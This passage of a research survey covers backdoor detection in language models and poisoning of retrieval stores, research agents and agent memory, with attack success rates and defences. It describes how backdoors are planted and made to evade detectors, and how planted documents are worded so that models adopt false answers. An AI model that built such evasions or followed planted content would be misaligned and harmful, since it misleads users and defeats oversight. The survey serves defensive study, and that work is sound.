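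The paper also suggests watching scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Poisoned models' scores differed from those of their clean counterparts by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. However, the defender in the paper's scenario doesn't have the clean counterpart for comparison. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, concluded that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

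### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the researchers found that their poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
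2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. It scores pieces of these strings by their effect on the model and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D$$

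*A* measures attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the other tokens. *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, with small corrections for degenerate answers. For example, the entropy is 3 bits if eight next tokens are equally likely, and it falls to zero if a trigger makes one token certain. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious because a trigger tends to work independently of the rest of the prompt, make the output predictable and replace the normal answer.

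The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other detection methods on some of the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target reply from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it.

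| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both rivals did worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason to be careful with any detection rate that comes only from a method's developers. These results also make a related proposal less promising, because it relies on much the same idea as ICLScan. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They measure the error of the suspect model and of a clean model on examples of a new backdoor, and flag the suspect if its error is lower by more than a set threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, they would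 flag a suspect with an error of 3.1 if the clean model's error was 4.0.

The scanner may depend on some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs none. In step 4 they used one measure for fixed replies and another, a program that looks for security flaws, for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else might need a measure that the scanner lacks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies, needs the model files and should be only one of several defences.

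Other researchers have had less success extracting triggers from poisoned models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the poisoned model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of several poisoned models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. No trigger ranked above 2,950th, even in a model with the same trigger and reply that Bullwinkel and colleagues had used.

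Neither group ran the whole scanner, and the later steps might have detected the poisoning in some of these cases. But those steps cannot find a trigger that never appears in the extracted text. How strongly a model memorises its poisoned examples probably depends on how its maker trained it.

### Reading the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weights alone, by measuring how fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. The calculation for a token *k* starts with

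$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x_k \rVert$$

Here Δ*W* is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference model in one part of the network, and $x_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the token there. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a token, σ should be large.

By itself, this measure is almost useless, because all fine-tuned versions of the same base model tend to react strongly to the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ and standard deviation *s* in clean models:

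$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, so its *z* is 0.5. Another token scores 9 but averages 5 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1, so its *z* is 4. The second token is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in advance, then tested it on new triggers in two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was a token from the trigger phrase. That token is usually only part of the phrase, so the defender still has to work out the rest.

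Khilar then adapted the attack to the method, and the score fell to 0 out of 16. In eight of those 16 models, the backdoor still worked every time. The method is therefore useful against attackers who don't know about it or don't bother to evade it, but a failure to find anything is weak evidence against a backdoor designed to evade it.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Khilar used a single artificial task, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Other research suggests that weight analysis is less effective on larger models. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research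 programme, also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models for which clean reference models are available.

### Comparing a model with its base

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compare a fine-tuned model with its base, but mostly look for the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. They planted five backdoors, one of them in two ways, in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They then made a second version of each of these six cases, meant to escape some of the tests, for a total of 12.

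One study compared models by their weights, their internal activity on ordinary text and their next-token probabilities. Its software turns each difference into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best method, based on the weights, put a word related to the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases.

The table shows the whale word with the best rank, out of 72,558 words, for the strongest version of each comparison. The last two columns cover backdoors the researchers designed to evade particular methods.

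| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Meant to escape comparisons of activity and output | Meant to escape comparisons of weights (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both groups. Evasion can make an attack less effective. When Hughes and colleagues tried to make their backdoors harder to detect, the average success rate of those that switched off refusals fell from about 39% to about 9%, though many of those that made answers negative still worked.

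Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls revealed some false detections. For one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, the best method ranked words about refusing as high in the control as in the poisoned model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which is true of many harmless models. Their method for finding triggers ranked several of them at or near the top, but also ranked them high in the controls. A defender would therefore have to test each candidate to see whether it changes the model's behavior.

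The ranks also make detection look easier than it is. The researchers knew to look for whales, while a defender would have to notice "whale" in a list of mostly unrelated words and decide that it mattered. In a model fine-tuned for a marine biology museum, the word would be expected. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and a smaller share might be harder to detect.

Any comparison with a base model assumes that the base is clean. If somebody poisoned the pretraining data, the base and the fine-tuned model may both contain the backdoor, and comparing them might not reveal it.

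### Monitoring a model in use

A company can also try to detect a trigger's effect while the model is in use. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. To build one, researchers record this activity for pairs of contrasting texts and find the direction in which it differs. The probe then measures how far the model's current activity lies in that direction and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

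*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes recognised, with an AUC above 0.99, when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Some of these probes used generic pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

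These results are excellent, but the researchers had built the backdoors and knew what to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that building a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. A probe for deception might miss a backdoor that makes a model recommend a particular product.

Rachapudi and colleagues describe ConfGuard, which looks for unusually confident predictions, since a triggered model may be almost certain of its next word. This works better for detecting fixed replies than behaviours with many possible outputs, such as insecure code. But normal answers can also be very predictable, for instance when an assistant quotes a standard contract. POTS, a method for developers who are still training a model, repeatedly fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for unusual drift in the weights. Rachapudi and colleagues warn that it can mistake early poisoning for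 normal behaviour.

### How many flagged models are really poisoned

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Let *p* be the share of models that are poisoned, *d* the share of poisoned models that the detector flags and *f* the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged models that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

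Suppose that a company scans 10,000 public models and that 1% of them are poisoned. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed replies, or 88%, so it might flag 88 of the 100 poisoned models. If it also flagged 1% of the 9,900 clean ones, that would add 99 false alarms:

$$\frac{88}{88 + 99} \approx 47\%$$

More than half of the flagged models would be clean. The next table shows how this fraction depends on the false alarm rate and the share of poisoned models. Nobody knows the true share, so both values are only examples.

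| False alarm rate | If 1% of models are poisoned | If 0.1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 8% |
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

The scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). After a change in how the clean models were trained, Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of six, then none of the six after a correction. Six models are also too few to establish a low rate. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test of another scanner on three poisoned and five clean models, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious".

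A false alarm does less harm if the detector also outputs a candidate trigger, since the company can test that trigger on new prompts. A negative result also lowers the chance that a model is poisoned. In the example with 1% false alarms, about 12 of the 9,813 models that pass are poisoned, so the chance falls from 1% to about 0.12%. But this holds only for backdoors that the scanner detects as often as the ones in its tests.

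### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good the tests become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier returns +1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it. The firm delivers a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application *x* into a slightly different one, *x*′, that gets the opposite decision:

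$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test *T* can tell $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier *h*:

$$\left|\Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\right| \approx 0$$

"Efficient" means running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

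| | If the bank can only submit inputs | If the bank has the full model and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers | Any | Certain networks with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve |
| What the attacker controls | The finished classifier | The random numbers used in training |

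The backdoor that can be added to any classifier uses digital signatures. The classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer when part of the input is a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. The bank could test inputs for years without finding one that activates the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the model itself, as a company using an open checkpoint can.

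The result for a bank with the full model is more worrying because it rules out every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. But it applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of random weights in which only the output layer is trained. Language models have many layers, and their developers train nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

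Both results also concern attackers who build the model or control its training. Someone who can only add poisoned examples has much less freedom, and Goldwasser and colleagues think the resulting backdoors would probably be detectable. Khilar cites a related argument by Kaneko that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that poisoned data can plant. Kaneko reasons that poisoning works only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and that a signature check nobody can forge is very hard to learn this way.

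This is less comforting for a company that downloads a checkpoint from a stranger, who may have set the weights directly. Khilar mentions later work that extends undetectability to some pretrained image models. Another extension covers a class of deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. None of the results Khilar lists is about language models, but they suggest that further work may overcome the limits of the 2022 theorem.

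The theorem therefore shows that no detector can be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoors in published experiments are hard to find. Many of those backdoors leave traces in the model's weights, memorised text or internal activity.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. This would preserve a backdoor, but a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that it had learned nothing.

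Because detection can fail, researchers have suggested ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The firm that trained the model could prove that it did so correctly, including how it chose random numbers. The bank could also add random noise to each application and average the decisions, so that small changes no longer matter. The noise helps only if it is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too much makes the classifier less accurate.

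## Experiments on retrieval stores and agent memory

A clean model can still give wrong answers, as happened with document D, the false leave policy. A retrieval store can also leak private text, either through stolen embeddings or because the search doesn't check who may read each document.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| False documents | The assistant gives wrong answers | Write access to something the company indexes |
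| Embedding inversion | Someone reconstructs private text from its embedding | A copy of the embeddings and, usually, use of the same embedding model |
| Lost access rights | An employee receives a document meant for others | An ordinary question |

### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must retrieve it for the question the attacker targets, and the model must then give the attacker's answer.

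Their comparisons on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, show that neither condition is enough alone. When the planted text only repeated the question, the search always found it, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. Attacks using false passages that were not tailored to the search succeeded 69% of the time, though the search missed about half of those passages.

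PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition. The attacker knows the question in advance but can't read the store or use the model. Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 88% to 97% of the time with seven other models.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection. A tiny share can be enough, as with backdoors in pretraining, but the reason here is simpler. The model receives only the few texts closest to the question, so the millions of others don't affect its answer.

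These conditions favored the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the retrieved texts were often all planted. The attack became less effective when the system retrieved more texts. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, reports that PoisonedRAG is much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the question. Employees can ask about their leave in many different ways, so an attacker may not be able to predict the wording.

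### One false document among honest ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, a harder test that allows only one planted text per question. The text states the wrong answer and presents the right one as out of date.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini with 921 questions from Natural Questions. The system retrieved ten passages, at most one of them planted. Korn also tried an ordinary false passage, of the kind that a careless colleague might write. The search retrieved this passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the model then gave the false answer 52.1% of the time:

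$$0.615 \times 0.521 \approx 32\%$$

This is close to the ordinary passage's overall success rate of 32.8%. The search retrieved the CorruptRAG text almost every time, and that attack succeeded on 83.0% of questions. If the search had always found the ordinary passage, the attack using it would presumably have succeeded on about 52%. By this rough estimate, better retrieval accounts for 19 percentage points of the difference between the two attacks and more persuasive wording for 31. In Korn's own breakdown, wording also mattered more than retrieval in three of the four system designs tested.

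The unpoisoned documents in a collection also affect how well poisoning attacks work. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added more texts with the correct answer to the collection and repeated the attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Original collection | Some correct texts added | Many correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
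| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, the search found only one correct text for most questions. The extra texts displaced some of the planted ones from the search results and gave the model more evidence against the rest. A realistic collection could resemble any of the three columns. Wikipedia may mention a famous person's birthplace on dozens of pages, while a company may state its leave allowance in one document.

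*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found large differences between collections. In a collection of security texts, the search retrieved the attacker's texts together 44.4% of the time, and the full attack succeeded in 11.1% of cases. In FEVER, a fact-checking collection, the search always retrieved them together.

### Newer models

Newer models are still vulnerable to planted text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models with one planted text per question, using only questions that the system answered correctly without the attack. In the paper's own attack, also called DenialRAG, the planted text states the correct answer and calls it a mistake. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

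| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did considerably worse than the older GPT-4o against CorruptRAG. A capable model may recognise a plain falsehood about a well-known fact. It's harder to reject a claim that the fact has changed, because companies use retrieval to give models newer information than they learned in training.

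These rates may be somewhat too high because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the model rejected it.

*Semantic Chameleon* reports attack success rates of 46.7% against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4, or 7, 9 and 14 successes in only 15 scenarios. Llama 4 clearly did worst, but a difference of two scenarios isn't enough to rank the other two.

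### The design of the system

Korn kept the model fixed and changed how the system used the documents. The table gives attack success only for the questions that each design answered correctly from clean documents.

| Design | Correct answers from clean documents | CorruptRAG success |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve once, then answer | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| An agent that decides when to search again | 92.4% | 43.8% |
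| One agent per document, followed by a debate | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| A model that examines whole articles by writing code | 91.5% | 24.4% |

The last design looks best, but it also typically gave the model about 2,600 passages to read instead of 10. Korn can't tell whether the model reasoned better about the contradiction or the honest passages outnumbered the false one by more.

The debate design was meant to handle conflicting documents, but it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything. Korn rebuilt the design with a different model from the original and warns that the rebuilding may partly explain this result.

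Users got little warning in any of the designs. An automated judge found that, under attack, the simplest design gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in 7.5% of responses. The true figure is probably about half that, because human checks confirmed only around 48.5% of the cases the judge put in this category.

### Defences that filter or question the documents

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five published defences on six models. The table shows how often CorruptRAG still succeeded on Natural Questions for four of them.

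| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-flash | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82% | 83% | 60% | 77% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 79% | 76% | 54% | 72% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of what it reads | 20% | 24% | 16% | 74% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones | 72% | 62% | 40% | 70% |
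| AstuteRAG | Has the model weigh the passages against its own knowledge | 4% | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | Gets separate answers from separate passages and combines them | 20% | 15% | 6% | 16% |

AstuteRAG almost eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but barely affected it on DeepSeek. AstuteRAG can work only if the model learned the answer in training and relies on it. The test questions were about public facts, many of which large models have learned. No model has learned this company's leave allowance, so AstuteRAG's best results probably wouldn't carry over to document D.

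TrustRAG reduced CorruptRAG's success on GPT-4o-mini only from 79% to 66% in this study, but from 88% to 4% in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, which used the same model and source of questions. The number of planted texts probably explains much of the gap, because TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages and a single false document doesn't form a group. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that more than 90% of the retrieved texts were planted.

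In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) saw the same pattern in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG cut responses containing the false answer from 96 to 32 out of 100. With one planted passage, the number stayed at 60.

A detector based on retrieval scores had the opposite problem. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none that used five, apparently because it couldn't pick out the planted passages when they made up most of the results. A company doesn't know how many passages an attacker will plant, so it would need defences that cover both cases.

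### How researchers count a success

Dahal and Xiong also show that the unchanged total of 60 hides a good deal. They recorded four answers to each question, with and without poison and with and without the defence, then counted how many false answers the defence prevented (*P*) and how many it introduced (*J*). The net reduction is

$$N = P - J = 20 - 20 = 0$$

By this count, TrustRAG had no net effect, since it appeared to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 others. The researchers read the 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. An automated judge that counted only false answers the model endorsed found that TrustRAG reduced them from 35 to 11.

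Not every defence does well on the better measure. Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, and the number of endorsed false answers, counted by the same judge, rose from 35 to 61. InstructRAG uses a similar idea and worked well on several larger models, but it hardly helped Mistral-7B. The effect of such instructions seems to depend heavily on their wording and on the model, so a company should test them on its own system before relying on them.

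### Isolating the passages and taking a vote

All these defences depend on the model's judgement or on recognising something odd about a passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which instead has the model answer separately from each passage, or each small group of passages. It then combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can count. An ordinary system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can affect how the model reads the rest.

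A vote shows the principle. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages and an attacker has planted two of them. Eight honest passages remain, each with one vote or none. Let $v_1$ be the honest votes for the leading answer, $v_2$ the honest votes for the runner-up and *c* the number of planted passages. The attacker can't change the result if

$$v_1 - v_2 > c$$

The attacker's best move is to give both votes to the runner-up, which gains at most two, so the leading answer needs a lead of at least three to be safe. In the table, the correct allowance is 25 days, and some old documents still list 20.

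| Honest votes for 25 | Honest votes for 20 | No answer | Lead | After two planted votes for 20 | Can the attacker change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 to 4 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 to 4 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 4 | Possibly, because of the tie |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 to 2 | Yes |

RobustRAG's guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it holds only if the number of planted passages that reach the model is limited. RobustRAG does not keep planted passages out of the search results, and no guarantee is possible once half of the ten passages are false.

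Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text needs more care, because "25 days" and "five weeks" may be the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, then has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at

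$$\mu = \min(0.2n, 3)$$

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten do, the threshold is 2, so a word that comes from only one planted passage disappears.

Tests of the defence used models with about 7 billion weights and one planted passage among ten. Under these conditions, the defence could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee has to allow for. On short-answer questions, attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time without the defence and at most 15% of the time with it. Accuracy without an attack usually changed little, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

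In the larger test by Zhurekbay and colleagues, between 3% and 44% of attacks still succeeded against RobustRAG, depending on the model, the questions and the attack. The highest rates were on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Isolation may be part of the reason, since a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine facts from two. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones.

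### When only one document holds the truth

The last row of the voting table is typical of many company questions. For example, one official document gives the leave allowance, and the other passages that the search returns are about something else. A single planted document then ties the vote, and two planted documents win it.

The keyword version does no better. If one legitimate passage and one planted passage each produce an answer, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.4. Both "25" and "30" pass, and the model has to choose between them without access to either document. Raising the threshold would remove both answers, and the employee would get no reply even though the store contains the correct answer.

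Xiang and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that useful benign passages have to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't reliably answer from the passages alone.

A company could add more copies of the official policy, similar to the enlarged collections that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested. That would help against an attacker who can plant only one document. But anyone who can write to the folder can make copies too, and the vote counts every passage, whether or not its source is independent. For facts like this one, it is better for the company to decide which document is authoritative and control who can change it.

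### Research agents on the open web

Deep research agents break a question into parts, run many web searches and write a long report. No company can control who writes to the web. Reading so many sources might seem to dilute the effect of a single false one.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted documents could lead research agents to endorse false conclusions. Across 100 research tasks, they wrote documents that supported a false conclusion and placed them among the agents' sources without publishing them online. They tested two open agent frameworks, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted an attack as successful only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

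No report included the false conclusion when the search results contained no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when they contained one. Adding more misleading documents had no consistent effect, nor did changing the misleading document's position in the search results. In the six open configurations, 66.2% of reports included the false conclusion when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

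The agents' models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access all classified as misleading, and those five included the three models that ran the open agents. Yet the models often missed the falsehood when the document was one source among many rather than the only thing they had to check.

The false conclusion also appeared in more reports when the agent encountered the document later. It appeared in 40.5% of reports when the agent encountered the document before starting its research and in 44.2% when this happened midway. The share rose sharply when the agent encountered the document just before writing the report, perhaps because little research remained that could contradict the conclusion.

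Zhu and colleagues tried telling the agent to verify evidence as it worked, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both measures reduced the problem, but even together they did not eliminate it. The researchers recommend checking each piece of evidence when it enters the agent's notes.

The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 cases. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time against the most vulnerable configuration. Because an agent searches repeatedly, the survey proposes measuring an attacker's power by how many entries they can add per round of searching rather than in total.

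An outsider can't predict an agent's exact searches, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that agents often rely on a small number of pages written by ordinary users for subjects such as finance, medicine and product recommendations. Text planted on one of those pages could affect a group of related questions, which weakens the objection that a real attacker wouldn't know the exact wording.

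### False entries in an agent's memory

A research agent's notes may last only until the report is finished, but other agents keep a permanent memory of earlier tasks and how they solved them. When one of these agents receives a new request, it searches this memory for similar cases to use as examples. A false entry can therefore mislead the agent weeks after someone planted it.

As in PoisonedRAG, attacks on agents have to meet two conditions. The agent has to retrieve the false entry, and the entry has to change what the agent does. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries that agents would retrieve when a request contained a trigger. They reported an average success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, and almost no effect on other requests.

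Zhang, Xin and colleagues then tested AgentPoison alongside earlier attacks designed for document stores. Both achieved high success rates against agents. The earlier attacks needed few changes because an agent's memory, like a document store, retrieves entries mainly by their similarity to the request.

An attacker may not need write access to an agent's memory. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), researchers used an agent only as ordinary users would. Their requests led the agent to save misleading records of its own work, which it later followed when responding to a different user. This attack works only if users share a memory, so giving each user a separate one would confine the damage to the attacker's own account. But the agent could then no longer use what it learned from one employee's task to help another.

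Defences against false documents are harder to apply to an agent's memory. A company can compare a suspicious leave policy with the official one, but it may have nothing to compare with the agent's record of how it handled a claim in March. A vote among retrieved records helps little if the agent has met the situation only once. Deleting the false entry may not be enough. An agent that has already acted on the entry may have saved the result as another example, and someone has to find that one too.

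Dehghantanha lists writable memory as the precondition for these attacks, which suggests that a simple protection is to leave it out of agents that don't need it. For example, an agent that files leave requests may not need to keep a record of how it filed previous ones.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings preserve the meaning of text so that search can work, and someone who steals them can use the same property to learn about the original text. A company might miss this risk and assume that embeddings are safe to store outside its own systems, because they look like meaningless lists of numbers.

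Suppose a thief obtains (12, 5), the embedding of document A, "Staff receive 25 days of annual leave", without its text. The thief can guess a text, embed it with the same model and measure how close it comes. The guess "Managers approve absences within a week" has the embedding (5, 12) and scores

$$\frac{12 \times 5 + 5 \times 12}{13 \times 13} = \frac{120}{169} \approx 0.71$$

The guess "How much holiday do I get?" scores 0.97, so the thief learns that the document is probably about holidays. Many texts would fit a two-number embedding equally well, but far fewer would fit the much longer embeddings used in real systems.

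Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, then repeatedly correct the guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target. The model recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and it also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. The attacker needed the stolen embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding model on other texts, but not its weights.

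Thirty-two tokens is only about 24 English words, and exact recovery becomes much less likely as texts get longer. The passages in Korn's experiment had about 100 words each. A thief could still do harm with a partial recovery that included a name and a diagnosis.

Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings made their method far less accurate while hardly affecting the search. Enough noise to hide every detail, however, would also change which documents rank nearest. An attacker who expected the noise could try training on noisy embeddings. The defence also doesn't help if the store keeps each passage's text next to its embedding, as many do, because a thief who copies the whole store can read the text directly.

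### Documents that lose their access rights

The last weakness can leak data without an attacker. The company's folders have access rights, so only the personnel department can open a draft list of redundancies. But the indexing program usually has to read every folder. If it copies the text into the vector store without the access rights, the search can't filter results by who is allowed to see them. An employee who asks whether any job cuts are coming may then get an accurate summary of the draft.

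Dehghantanha compares this to a familiar flaw in web applications, in which a program fetches whatever record a user requests without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. The comparison is a good one, but the retrieval flaw is easier to trigger by accident because the employee only has to ask about the subject, not request a particular record.

A company would learn little from a success rate here, because a search that ignores access rights will return the draft whenever it is among the closest documents. The company can check for this problem by asking the same question from two accounts with different rights.

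The system should apply access rights before it ranks the documents. Suppose the assistant keeps the two closest documents and the employee may not read either. If the system removes them after ranking, the assistant has nothing to answer from, although the third-closest document might have been useful and permitted. If the system searches only the documents the employee may read, it finds that third document. The rights also have to stay current, or an employee who changes departments will keep their old access until the next indexing.

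Filtering the final answer is a weaker substitute, because by then the model has already read the draft and can reveal its contents in other words. An agent with web access can also reveal information through its behaviour. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that an observer could infer a user's characteristics from the sequence of sites a local research agent visited and details of its network traffic, without seeing its queries.

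## Studies of system prompt disclosure and manipulation

An employee might get the company's assistant to reveal its system prompt. An administrator might rewrite the prompt in the settings. A retrieved document might contain an instruction that the model follows instead of the prompt, which stays unchanged.

| Event | Does the stored prompt change? | Whose answers change? | Where it might show |
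|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the prompt | No | Nobody's | In a log of the conversation |
| Someone rewrites the stored prompt | Yes | Everyone's | In a comparison with the approved version |
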